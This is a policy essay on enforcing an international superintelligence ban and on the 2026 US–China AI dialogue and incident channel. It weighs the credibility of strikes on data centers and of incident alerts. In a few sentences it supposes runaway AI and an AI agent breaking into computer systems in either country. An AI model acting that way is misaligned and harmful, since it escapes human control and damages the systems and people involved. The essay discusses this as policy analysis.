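The threat of force would be believable against a country without nuclear weapons, especially if the United States and China both supported it. It is much less believable against a nuclear power, which could still retaliate with nuclear missiles even if the agreement made bombing its data centers legal. A leader should accept a serious risk of nuclear retaliation only to avert an enormous harm, so the threat's credibility depends heavily on whether the enforcers really believe in the danger described in the agreement.

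The violator probably would not share that belief, because otherwise it would have little reason to build a superintelligence. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the coalition would attack and a 50% chance that an attack would work. The threat then lowers its project's chance of success by only 10%, which is unlikely to deter a violator that expects the project to bring dominance or safety from its enemies.

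An agreement could make the threat of force somewhat more credible. It would set limits in advance, so a government that broke them could not easily claim to be surprised by the response. Members could also promise not to treat a limited strike on an illegal project as an act of war. But a state that had secretly broken the agreement might well break this promise too, and retaliate.

The hardest violation to deal with would be one by the United States or China, which under the draft would at first be the only members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The UN Security Council has a similar weakness, since each of its five permanent members, all nuclear powers, can veto a decision to use force against itself. If China broke the ban, the United States would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed rival, much as it would without an agreement. The agreement would probably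 give it better intelligence and more foreign support, but fear of Chinese retaliation would still be the main obstacle to a strike.

Force might also be unnecessary against a nuclear power with a small AI industry. Russia, for example, depends on foreign chips, so a joint American and Chinese embargo could slow its projects without putting anyone's cities at risk.

Neither government seems close to accepting a ban. At the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. In early December, leading Chinese AI experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development but supported cooperation with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in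 yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. One of them, Gong Ke, suggested safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The first US-China talks on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". That November the two countries nevertheless reached a limited agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

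Interest revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the American and Chinese governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In September, officials from the two countries held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement kept the usual term.

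Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

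Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should ensure AI remains under human control. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ.

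United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November 27. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, had chaired the first. Putting economic officials in charge makes it easier to keep talking when military relations are bad, but those officials would not plan a strike or judge whether a nuclear arsenal could survive.

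The incident channel could help most by preventing mistakes about who is responsible for an attack, the question that divided players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

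An alert would help only if the other side believed it, and a government that had attacked on purpose could also blame a runaway AI. Suppose half of all serious incidents are accidents. If governments send an alert after 90% of accidents but also after 30% of deliberate attacks, an alert means there is a 75% chance that the incident was an accident. If they also had to share technical records, and this cut false alerts to 5% of deliberate attacks, that chance would rise to about 95%. Sharing the records would be difficult because they might reveal how a company's best models work.

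Exchanging testing methods could modestly change how dangerous each side thinks the other's project is. It might reassure leaders that their rival takes accidents seriously, or convince them that its models are more powerful than they thought. An understanding about human control of weapons could ease fears of an accidental war, but it would not prevent people from ordering an attack or using AI to dominate another country. None of the announced measures limits the size of training runs, opens data centers to inspectors or makes either nuclear arsenal more secure.

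The United States has tightened restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chinese officials who suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back could take this as confirmation.

The incident channel has not yet been used in a serious crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, so a direct line does not guarantee that the other side will answer.
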